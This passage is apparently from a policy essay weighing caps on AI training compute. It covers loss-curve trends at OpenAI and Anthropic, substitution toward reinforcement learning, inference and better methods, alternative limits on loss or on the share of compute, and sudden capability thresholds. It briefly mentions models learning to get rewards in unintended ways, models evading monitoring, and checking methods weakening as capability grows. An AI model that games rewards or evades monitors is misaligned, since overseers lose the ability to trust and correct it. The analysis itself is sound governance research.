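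*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic published two weeks after OpenAI published its curve, shows that Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell over time. According to Techkoll's summary, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies measure loss on different text, so the levels aren't comparable, but the shapes of the curves suggest that the flat stretch had more to do with OpenAI than with pretraining in general.

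### Why did OpenAI's loss start falling faster?

One possible cause is AI-assisted research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal Anthropic data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes its main finding as that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

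The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts this reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running notes begun in 2024. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused OpenAI's speed-up, it may also have caused Anthropic's.

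That objection weakens the evidence from Anthropic, but it can't explain OpenAI's loss data, because those data measure pretraining, which comes before reinforcement learning. Also, if AI had doubled the speed of pretraining research at OpenAI, one might expect loss to fall by about 0.044 a year instead of 0.022, still well below the observed 0.156.

A delayed scale-up explains more of it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls this the null hypothesis that METR should have discussed. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding better methods and its data centers grew. It then fixed its problems and used the better methods and the larger data centers together. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. The five or six months between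 that model and GPT-6.2 were also long enough for another large training run, which outsiders think takes three to four months.

The timing fits a 2025 prediction by a commenter under *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* that the first one-gigawatt data center campuses serving a single AI company, including OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, would be complete in 2026. A delay at one company would also explain why Anthropic's curve bends less. I think catching up after a delay is the best explanation, though gw doesn't claim to have proved it, and some AI-assisted research could have been going on too. A company that is catching up should slow down once it has used up its stored methods and spare compute, whereas AI-assisted research should keep the pace high or raise it further.

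The break in the curve might also be an artefact of measurement, a worry raised by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI scaling. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt about this, but mentions that OpenAI's held-out sample is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss *per token* rises even if the model predicts the text just as well. If the new tokenizer needed 10 percent fewer tokens for the same code, a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 1.01 instead of 0.91. Without a correction, the change could hide real progress during the flat stretch after GPT-4. The change wouldn't produce the fall since February 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

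Another possibility is that newer models improved specifically at code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the training data as one source of continuing gains. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better, but may be no better at predicting anything else. Anthropic's curve comes from different text, so the whole acceleration is unlikely to be an artefact, but we can't determine from that curve how much of OpenAI's sevenfold change is real.

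### Capability did not jump along with loss

If lower loss brings more capability, a sevenfold acceleration in the fall of loss should show up in capability scores, but so far it hasn't. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index has a matching break in early 2026. One could take this as evidence that K′(L) is small, so that even a rapid fall in loss adds little capability.

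In an unfinished research note of December 5, METR researchers suggest another explanation. Models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. OpenAI may have relied on such gains during the flat years and on pretraining afterward, so total capability could have risen steadily while the source of the gains changed. The hypothesis fits a comparison in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026), where GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

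A compute cap would count reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Even if returns to pretraining had been flat, returns to total training compute could have been steep, and a pretraining loss curve would not show it.

### The missing plot

All these curves have date on the horizontal axis. Developers change compute, algorithms and data between releases, so each curve combines the effects of all three. Raschka is confident that pretraining has not reached a plateau, but would still like OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that version, nobody outside the company can calculate L′(C).

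Accounting for algorithmic progress, the missing variable, could completely change the picture. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly tenfold or more, though the estimates are very uncertain. At the slower rate of 2.8 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues use, a developer could match GPT-4's loss after three years with about a twentieth of the compute. OpenAI's nearly flat stretch could therefore mean that the company used its better methods to make models cheaper, or that compute grew and achieved nothing. GPT-4.5's good score favors the first explanation.

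The floor of the loss, L0, is also unknown, and how much an improvement is worth depends on it. If L0 for OpenAI's code sample is 0.3, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed a quarter of the reducible loss. With an exponent of 0.155, that would take about 6 times the compute if methods hadn't changed. If L0 is 0.6, the same fall removed almost half of the reducible loss and would take about 70 times the compute. These figures are only illustrative because the exponent comes from other text, but they show how little we can learn about returns from the published numbers.

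### What is left of the premise

For 2023 to 2025, the evidence supports only the claim that OpenAI's pretraining loss on its own code barely changed, apart from GPT-4.5. That made flat returns a reasonable guess at the time, especially for people who saw disappointing models and had no internal data. But flat returns were never established, because OpenAI mostly wasn't testing for them and Anthropic's loss kept falling.

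The claim that returns are flat is harder to defend for 2026. The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen quickly, and if gw is right, this is partly because the company finally used more compute. Someone can still hold that returns are flat by attributing nearly all of the fall to better methods, or by arguing from the capability indexes that lower loss adds little capability. Neither position has been refuted, but supporting either one requires results from models that differ in training compute and little else, which only the developers have.

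The claim that returns to training compute have been flat is unverified. Some arguments for a cap depend on it, and so does the symmetry objection that such a cap would also add little safety. If better methods explain most of the recent fall in loss, a limit on compute alone would not restrict the main source of progress.

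## If training compute is capped, where does progress go instead?

A cap on training compute limits only one source of a model's capability. Developers can still spend more compute on running their models, look for better methods, and do more reinforcement learning unless the cap counts it. The years from 2023 to early 2026 show roughly how far this could take them, because capability rose while OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved, apart from GPT-4.5.

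### Same loss, different capability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

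o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Reasoning training and longer thinking together therefore added about twice as much as size did. Scores also rose across Anthropic models with nearly the same loss, from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 133 for 3.6 and 140 for 3.7.

GPT-4.5's larger size still came with a real gain of ten points in the table, and the model didn't reason at length before it answered. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the same reasoning training would have added to GPT-4.5.

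### What would earlier caps have stopped?

Suppose governments had capped training compute in early 2023 at 10^24 FLOP, at GPT-4's level, or at 10^26 FLOP. Developers publish few compute figures, so any account of what would have happened relies on rough estimates. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that the pretraining behind o3 used between 8 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^26. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024.

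There is only a hint of how much compute went into training GPT-4.5. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on remarks by OpenAI staff, quotes their convention that each whole version number stands for a hundredfold increase in compute. The half step from GPT-4 would then be a tenfold increase, to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

DeepSeek made R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, by training DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, this took about a fifth as much compute as V3's pretraining, which brings the total to around 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

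| Model | Estimated training compute, in FLOP | Cap of 10^24 | Cap at GPT-4's level | Cap of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | stopped | allowed | allowed |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero | 3.6 × 10^24 | stopped | allowed | allowed |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | stopped | allowed | allowed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | stopped | stopped | allowed |
| o3 | 8 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 | stopped | stopped | unclear |
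| GPT-4.5 | 2 × 10^26 | stopped | stopped | stopped |

This is a counterfactual, and it holds developers' plans fixed. Under a real cap they would have trained different models.

GPT-4.5 is the only model that the 10^26 cap would clearly have stopped, and OpenAI soon replaced it. The cap might also have stopped o3, but OpenAI could probably have built something similar on a slightly smaller base model. So the cap would have cost little and prevented little, as the symmetry objection predicts. But this is because developers had other ways to improve their models, not because extra compute was worthless.

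A cap at GPT-4's level would have been much less strict in practice than it looks in the table. GPT-4o came out fourteen months after GPT-4, with a loss of 0.904, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2.8 a year, OpenAI could have matched GPT-4 by then with less than a third of the compute. Something close to GPT-4o would probably have fit under the cap, even if the change of tokenizer hides part of its improvement. Reasoning training would also have fit. R1-Zero is well under the cap, and Epoch AI reports that reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, from 10 to 71 percent.

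The cap of 10^24 FLOP, by contrast, would have stopped every model in the table, including GPT-4. By the usual approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, it allows a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, a model under the cap could have matched GPT-4's loss after about three years, in early 2026. The cap would have prevented, or at least delayed, most of the uses society has made of AI since GPT-4, along with whatever harm came with them.

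### Reinforcement learning

A compute cap limits reinforcement learning only if it covers all training rather than pretraining alone. At first this makes little difference, because early reasoning training took so little compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which probably started from the same base model. The additional training probably took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Together with longer thinking, it raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 48 to 77 percent, and on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark from 50 to 95 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the same compute spent on more pretraining would hardly have changed either score, but a cap on total FLOP counts both uses equally.

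Reasoning training may not fit under a cap for long. At the time of Epoch AI's analysis, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. If pretraining a base model used half of a 10^26 FLOP cap, and reasoning training started at a tenth of that amount, tenfold growth would bring reasoning training to the other half of the cap within five months.

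Reinforcement learning may also need a lot of compute. Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of reinforcement learning than per hour of pretraining. This is because pretraining corrects the model on every token of text, while in reinforcement learning the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets feedback on whether its answer was right. If Ord is correct, the gains that took little compute came from drawing out knowledge the base model already had, and further gains will require far more compute. A cap on total training compute would then restrict reinforcement learning, but only after the first large gains.

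Where progress goes also depends on what counts as training. Reinforcement learning often uses a reward model, a separate model that grades answers, and existing rules don't count the compute that goes into it. Developers also use distillation, which trains small models on the outputs of large ones. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capability with 3 percent as much training compute.

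Whether Microsoft's phi-4 would be legal under a cap of 10^24 FLOP depends on what counts as training compute. Training its 14 billion parameters on roughly 10 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the cap. But GPT-4o wrote part of the training data, and Epoch AI estimates that generating it took compute equal to about a quarter of the pretraining budget. Including that compute would bring phi-4 to 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the cap. Aguirre's rule would also include GPT-4o's own training compute, which would put phi-4 far over. The European AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the rescinded US order did not.

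### Inference compute and tools

Neither kind of cap covers the compute used to run a finished model. A developer can run the model for longer on a problem, sample many attempts, or connect it to a search engine and a programming environment. Epoch AI notes that o3 does significantly better with tools than without them, with no additional training compute.

Aguirre's second cap, which limits a running system to 10^20 FLOP per second, covers some of this. But at that speed a system could perform 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a day, over 40 percent of the compute used to train GPT-4, so the cap would mainly prevent very fast thinking.

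Unlike capability that comes from training, capability that comes from inference has to be paid for each time it is used. If a model needs hours of computation per problem, a thief who copies it also needs the chips to run it. The cost also keeps some legitimate users away, so it reduces the benefit as well as the danger, though perhaps not equally.

### Better methods

A cap on FLOP also does not restrict algorithmic progress, whether it covers pretraining or all training. Compute in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year, and better methods have added the equivalent of a further 2.8-fold increase each year. Together they multiply *effective* compute, the amount older methods would need to get the same results, by about 11 a year. Under a binding cap, compute stops growing and effective compute grows only 2.8-fold a year, which is 43 percent of the earlier pace on a logarithmic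 scale. If methods improve tenfold a year, as some estimates suggest, the figure is 62 percent.

If a developer were held at 10^26 FLOP for three years, efficiency gains would make that compute equivalent to 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP at today's efficiency. Under Gundlach and colleagues' scaling law, that lowers the reducible loss from 0.100 to 0.062.

All this assumes that methods improve just as quickly under a cap, but some methods help only in large runs. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gains a larger advantage over earlier recurrent networks as scale increases. The 2022 finding that model size and training data should grow together also matters a great deal in very large runs but little in small ones.

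The scaling law shows how this can happen. Suppose a new method raises the exponent from α₁ to α₂ and matches the old method at some amount of compute C*. At a larger amount C, the old method would need

(C / C*)^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

times as much compute to reach the same loss. If the exponent rises from 0.14 to 0.155 and the two methods are equal at 10^20 FLOP, the new one is worth a factor of 1.6 at 10^22, 2.7 at 10^24 and 4.4 at 10^26. A developer capped at 10^24 would get much less out of the invention, and might not notice it in a small test.

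Developers can also use large models to train smaller ones. Meta used a larger model, Behemoth, as the teacher when training its smaller Llama 4 models. Raschka describes pretraining as the foundation for later gains, since it gives a model the knowledge that post-training lets it access. A cap that keeps developers from training a large base model may therefore also prevent some of the gains they would have built on it.

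If M stands for the quality of methods, the capability that one more unit of compute brings is

∂K/∂C + (∂K/∂M) × M′(C).

The scaling curve shows only the gain from more compute with methods held fixed. It leaves out the gain from methods that developers find, or can use, only because they train at that scale. If that gain is large, a cap gives up more benefit and averts more harm than the curve suggests, even if the curve is nearly flat. The argument that a pause would sacrifice little benefit and the objection that it would also avert little harm would then both rest on an underestimate of what the extra compute does.

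M′(C) could also be negative. A company barred from doing one giant run has chips left over for thousands of small experiments, and its researchers have more reason to look for efficiency. They can also fit scaling curves to small runs to predict which methods will help at larger scales. Byrnes's worry about pushing effort into algorithms applies to this case. The transformer shows that some important methods depend on scale, but we can't infer from it which effect would be larger now.

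### Limiting the loss instead

Pachocki's proposal avoids part of this problem. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross them until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as wanting an industry standard that specifies a first limit and what developers must achieve before exceeding it.

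A limit on loss applies no matter how the developer reached that loss. If a better method gets a model to a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, the model still breaks a limit of 0.72. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who isn't sure loss is exactly the right metric but considers it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency.

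A limit on loss would miss progress from chain-of-thought reasoning, which OpenAI acknowledges doesn't lower loss, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A limit of 0.88 set in 2023 would have allowed o1 and o3. It would have stopped GPT-4.5 and probably no other OpenAI model before GPT-5.3. Unlike a cap on total training compute, it would have let developers scale up reinforcement learning for as long as they could pay for it.

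Kaplan's reply raises three drawbacks:

- Loss misses what reinforcement learning adds.
- Developers can shift the number through the way they train a model or format the test.
- A limit on loss gives developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous route.

Lorica adds, also from Anthropic's post, that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

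Kaplan wants to track general capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, rather than set a single limit. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others and keep working with outside evaluators. These measures relate more directly to the danger than loss does, but they are harder to turn into a rule because developers can forecast loss before a run, while they can test a model's ability to evade monitoring only after training it. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to oaoage's summary, he also cautions that the evidence is preliminary and circumstantial.

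Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens removes this difference and makes the companies easier to compare.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and wants to slow it down, thinks a loss limit would help but prefers other proposals. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example of how developers could game the limit. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z never writes it and has infinite loss on ordinary text, but can still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick. Subtler ones, such as an unusual tokenizer or a training objective other than predicting the next token, might leave even an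 honest auditor unsure what counts as cheating.

They are more worried about progress outside pretraining. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. Better methods would also accumulate unused, so they would prefer to limit pretraining research too. They still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they think a first standard could be extended later.

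Larsen and colleagues treat progress outside pretraining as a sign that the limit is incomplete rather than harmful. This counters Kaplan's first drawback but not the third, because a limit that moves effort toward a more dangerous kind of training can do harm even if it slows progress overall.

### How much progress would remain?

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure substitution directly. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured each base model's loss in a way that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from that loss and the model's release date.

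At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of their improvement (interval 35 to 75 percent) came without any reduction in loss. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code. If it also holds for the leading companies, a loss limit can slow progress by roughly half at most.

Ivanov doubts that the result carries over, and it could overstate or understate the pace that would remain under a limit. Developers of open models can learn from the outputs of stronger closed ones. A limit that applied to everyone would cut off some of that help, so less than half the pace might remain. But companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and talent into post-training than they did in the 18 months studied. The study is also weak evidence about a cap on FLOP, which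 leaves developers free to improve pretraining methods but restricts the amount of reinforcement learning.

### Limiting the share of compute

Another approach limits the share of its compute a company may use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log how they use their chips, publish the breakdown and let an independent auditor check it. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 19 percent for serving customers. Under the limit, much of the research compute would go to customers and safety work instead. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They don't expect that year to be enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

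A limit on the share of a company's compute that goes to research covers large training runs, reinforcement learning, data generation, and the many small experiments that a cap on single runs would encourage. It also reduces forgone value, because the chips can still run existing models for users. However, research compute can still grow as the company adds chips. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent reduces research compute by a factor of about 4.3, and a company that doubles its chips every year makes up for that in a little over two years.

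It is hard to decide what counts as capability research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they ignore activities that need little computation. That is sensible for an auditor, but it would miss a clever idea that takes few chips to test. Anthropic already discloses how it allocates its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

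### When does substitution change the balance?

Let ΔK be the capability that a cap would withhold if developers couldn't replace it, and s the share that they do replace by other means. Each point of capability brings a benefit b. It brings a harm h if it comes from larger training runs and h′ if it comes from the replacement. Then

benefit forgone = b × (1 − s) × ΔK

harm avoided = (h − s × h′) × ΔK.

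If both routes are equally dangerous (h′ = h), substitution multiplies cost and safety by the same factor, 1 − s, whether or not returns are flat. In the earlier example with steep returns, a cap withheld 10 points, each with a benefit of 20 and a harm of 30. If developers replace half of them, the benefit forgone falls from 200 to 100 and the harm avoided from 300 to 150. The cap's net value before enforcement falls from 100 to 50, which still exceeds the unchanged enforcement cost of 15.

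If the replacement is more dangerous, the safety gained from the cap shrinks faster than its cost. At 40 of harm per point, the five replaced points cause 200 of harm, so the cap avoids only 100 and breaks even before enforcement costs. At 45 per point, the cap produces a net loss of 25. At 20 per point, it avoids 200 of harm and gives up 100 of benefit, so its net value is the same as if developers had replaced nothing.

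Under flat returns, a cap can bind because developers overestimate what larger runs will bring. If the cap makes them move the money for those runs into reinforcement learning or better methods, they may gain *more* capability than the cap withheld. Then s is greater than 1, and the cap speeds up AI, bringing society both more benefit and more harm. This is roughly the result Byrnes fears.

Much therefore depends on whether h′ is larger than h, and there is little evidence on that. Kaplan's concern about reinforcement learning is plausible, because reinforcement learning rewards results and a model can learn to get the reward in ways its developers didn't intend. People can read some of the reasoning a model does at inference time, which is an advantage, but Pachocki expects the main current methods of checking models to become less reliable as capability grows. Better pretraining methods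 may be the worst substitute for the capped compute, since they reduce the compute needed for a given capability for everyone who learns of them, including developers no one inspects.

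## Can a small gain in capability bring a large jump in danger?

The benefits a cap gives up and the safety it adds shrink together only if harm rises smoothly with capability. If small improvements can instead "unlock" risky capabilities, as CSET suggested, a cap that withholds a single point of capability could prevent a disaster while giving up very little. A small gain could be dangerous if it makes long tasks feasible or supplies the last missing part of a project.

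### Long tasks

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, one error ruins the task, and errors are independent of each other. The model then completes a task of t steps with probability p^t. The longest task that it completes with probability s has

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. Small differences in p matter a great deal when p is close to 1:

| Reliability per step | Length completed half the time | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
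|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 90% | 37% |
| 99.95% | 1,386 steps | 95% | 61% |

An increase in a model's accuracy from 99 to 99.5 percent is barely noticeable on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of the tasks the model can do. CSET's projected pass rates for AI-written programs rise from about 65 percent for a computing budget of $10 million to 80 percent for $1 billion and 90 percent for $1 trillion. These gains also matter more in longer tasks. If a project needs ten programs and all of them must work, its chance of success rises from 1 to 11 to 35 percent.

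*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives this formula and then tests how well models carry out long tasks. Each model received a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a model that fails has made a mistake in carrying out steps it knows.

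They first tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best model had less than a 50 percent chance of having made no mistakes. A model with a constant reliability of 99 percent per turn would not have fallen that low until turn 69. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and the gains from size did not seem to diminish.

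The early failures happen partly because one error makes later errors more likely. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterward. This happened even with models of over 200 billion parameters, but not with models trained to reason.

In another test, the models received many words at once and had to give the right sum at least 80 percent of the time. Even very large models could not handle more than about six words without reasoning. With reasoning, Claude-4 Sonnet handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's fivefold lead corresponds to a reliability of 99.99 percent per step, compared with 99.95 percent for Claude-4 Sonnet.

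Adding up numbers is much simpler than real work, and Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Their measure also does not account for correcting mistakes. An agent that notices and undoes its errors can complete long tasks with lower reliability per step.

Making a model more reliable still takes a lot of compute, even when tasks are long. When errors are rare, the task length H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model has to halve its error rate to double H. Suppose, for illustration, that the error rate falls in proportion to the reducible loss. With the exponent of 0.155 from Gundlach and colleagues, ten times the compute would lengthen tasks by 43 percent, and doubling their length would take nearly 90 times the compute.

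If capability means performance on tasks, a model that can suddenly do jobs twice as long has become much more capable, whatever its score on short questions. The long-task mechanism is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that returns are flat, rather than a reason to think a cap could improve safety with little loss of capability if they are. The mechanism also applies to benefits, and Sinha and colleagues use it to argue that further investment in compute may be worthwhile, because an AI agent's economic value may depend on how long a task it can finish.

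Harmful projects may need less reliability than useful ones, though. At 99.5 percent reliability per step, a model completes a 1,000-step project 0.7 percent of the time, which no employer would accept. But with 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49 percent. An attacker who loses nothing by failing could use such a model long before a company could. This advantage disappears if a failed attempt alerts the defenders or uses up scarce materials. Legitimate users can also retry when a computer can check the result.

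### Projects with a missing part

A project may also need several different abilities and fail until the last of them is available. If the parts succeed or fail independently, the chance that the whole project succeeds is the product

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where each q is the chance of success on one part. Suppose a harmful project has five parts, and someone using an AI model can do four of them with 90 percent reliability. As long as the fifth is impossible, the project never succeeds. If a slightly better model can do the fifth part half the time, the chance of success rises from 0 to 33 percent. An index that averages many abilities would hardly change.

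A better model makes no difference to the chance of success if two parts are missing and it supplies only one, because the product is still zero. If the missing part is physical, such as obtaining a controlled material, a model may not be able to supply it at all.

People can also supply the parts of an attack that a model can't, so a novice may need a much later model than an expert does. Because potential attackers differ in skill, they become dangerous at different levels of model capability, and total harm rises more smoothly than it would with a single threshold. A sharp jump is more likely if a few actors could do most of the damage, or if the danger comes from the model acting on its own.

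### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models gain abilities in jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody can predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian as examples. On these tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved rapidly. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues warned that dangerous abilities might also appear suddenly as developers scale up.

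Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates these jumps. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for partly right answers. Suppose the right answer is ten tokens long, and a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent as the model grows. Its exact-match score then goes from 0.1 to 3 to 35 percent, which looks like a sudden leap. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how underlying measures such as loss follow a smooth, predictable curve across the same range of sizes.

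The reply is less reassuring than it sounds because, as with long tasks, a small gain in the chance of success per step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole task. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an attack with one wrong step may fail, so a metric that gives no partial credit is often the right one for questions about harm. If Schaeffer and colleagues are correct, the jumps still happen, but someone who tracks the chance of success per step can anticipate them.

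Some jumps also remain when researchers change the metric. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and some translation tasks as examples. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that smooth metrics, such as the Brier score, can register progress where there is none. The Brier score is the squared error of the probabilities a model gives the possible answers, so lower is better. On questions with four equally common answers, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option scores 1.5 on average. A model that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75, though neither model has learned anything about the questions.

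Later work ties abilities to pretraining loss instead of model size. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this account, in which a model performs at chance on a difficult task until its loss falls below a critical level. The review also reports an analysis of 34 models, in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before that change, the models had gained little ability to learn from the text in their context.

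*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in small models. The results of the 2026 study of multi-hop reasoning fit this pattern, but the study covers too few model sizes to settle the matter. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions a less dramatic explanation, that larger models get predictably better at using examples in a prompt and following instructions.

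So individual skills can appear abruptly, at least in small models. None of these studies tested whether a whole harmful project, which would combine many skills, becomes feasible abruptly. But if critical levels of loss exist, a model could cross one even where the scaling curve is flat. Under the scaling law of Gundlach and colleagues, going from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP lowers loss by only 0.03, but a critical level could lie within that 0.03.

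### Why the symmetry returns on average

A small gain in capability could also bring a large jump in benefit, and a cap could prevent that jump. A company that can accept one error in a thousand cases can't hand over a job to a model that makes two, because someone would still have to check every case. Once the model reaches the required reliability, the company saves most of the cost of checking.

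If nobody knows where the thresholds are, a cap that prevents a smaller gain in capability gives up less expected benefit and prevents less expected harm, even though each threshold is sharp. Suppose that crossing a danger threshold causes 3,000 units of harm, and that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere on a 100-point scale of capability. A gain of 10 points has a 10 percent chance of crossing it, for an expected harm of 300 units. A gain of 1 point has a 1 percent chance, for an expected harm of 30. If a benefit threshold worth 2,000 units is equally hard to locate, the expected benefits are 200 and 20. These numbers match the earlier worked example, where harm rose smoothly.

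In general, if D is the harm from crossing the threshold and f(K) is the probability per point that it lies at capability K, then

R′(K) = D × f(K).

Expected harm rises smoothly wherever f is spread out, even if actual harm would come all at once. This remains true after society has safely passed part of the scale. If capability stands at 60 and the threshold must lie above that, a gain of 10 points has a 25 percent chance of crossing it, and a gain of 1 point has a tenth of that chance, or 2.5 percent.

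This result depends on what we assume about the danger threshold. In the table below, the cap lowers capability by 10 points under steep returns and by 1 point under flat returns. It reduces the benefit by 200 units in the first case and 20 in the second.

| Assumption about the danger threshold | Harm avoided, steep returns | Harm avoided, flat returns |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere | 300 | 30 |
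| 20 percent chance that it lies within the next point, otherwise equally likely anywhere above | 818 | 600 |
| Certain to lie between 2 and 10 points ahead | 3,000 | 0 |
| Equally likely anywhere, but crossing it is 100 times worse | 30,000 | 3,000 |

The second row supports the argument for a cap that forgoes little benefit. Under flat returns, the cap forgoes a tenth as much benefit as under steep returns but provides almost three quarters as much safety. The third row shows that knowing more about the threshold can also count against a cap. If the danger is known to lie a few points further on, and flat returns would keep developers from reaching it even without a cap, the cap forgoes some benefit and adds no safety.

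In the last row, cost and safety still shrink by the same factor, so the symmetry holds. But the cap is clearly worth having under flat returns, even after subtracting an enforcement cost of 15. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be far worse than any breakthrough would be good can therefore accept the symmetry objection's reasoning and still support the cap because of the size of the harm, rather than because the cap costs little.

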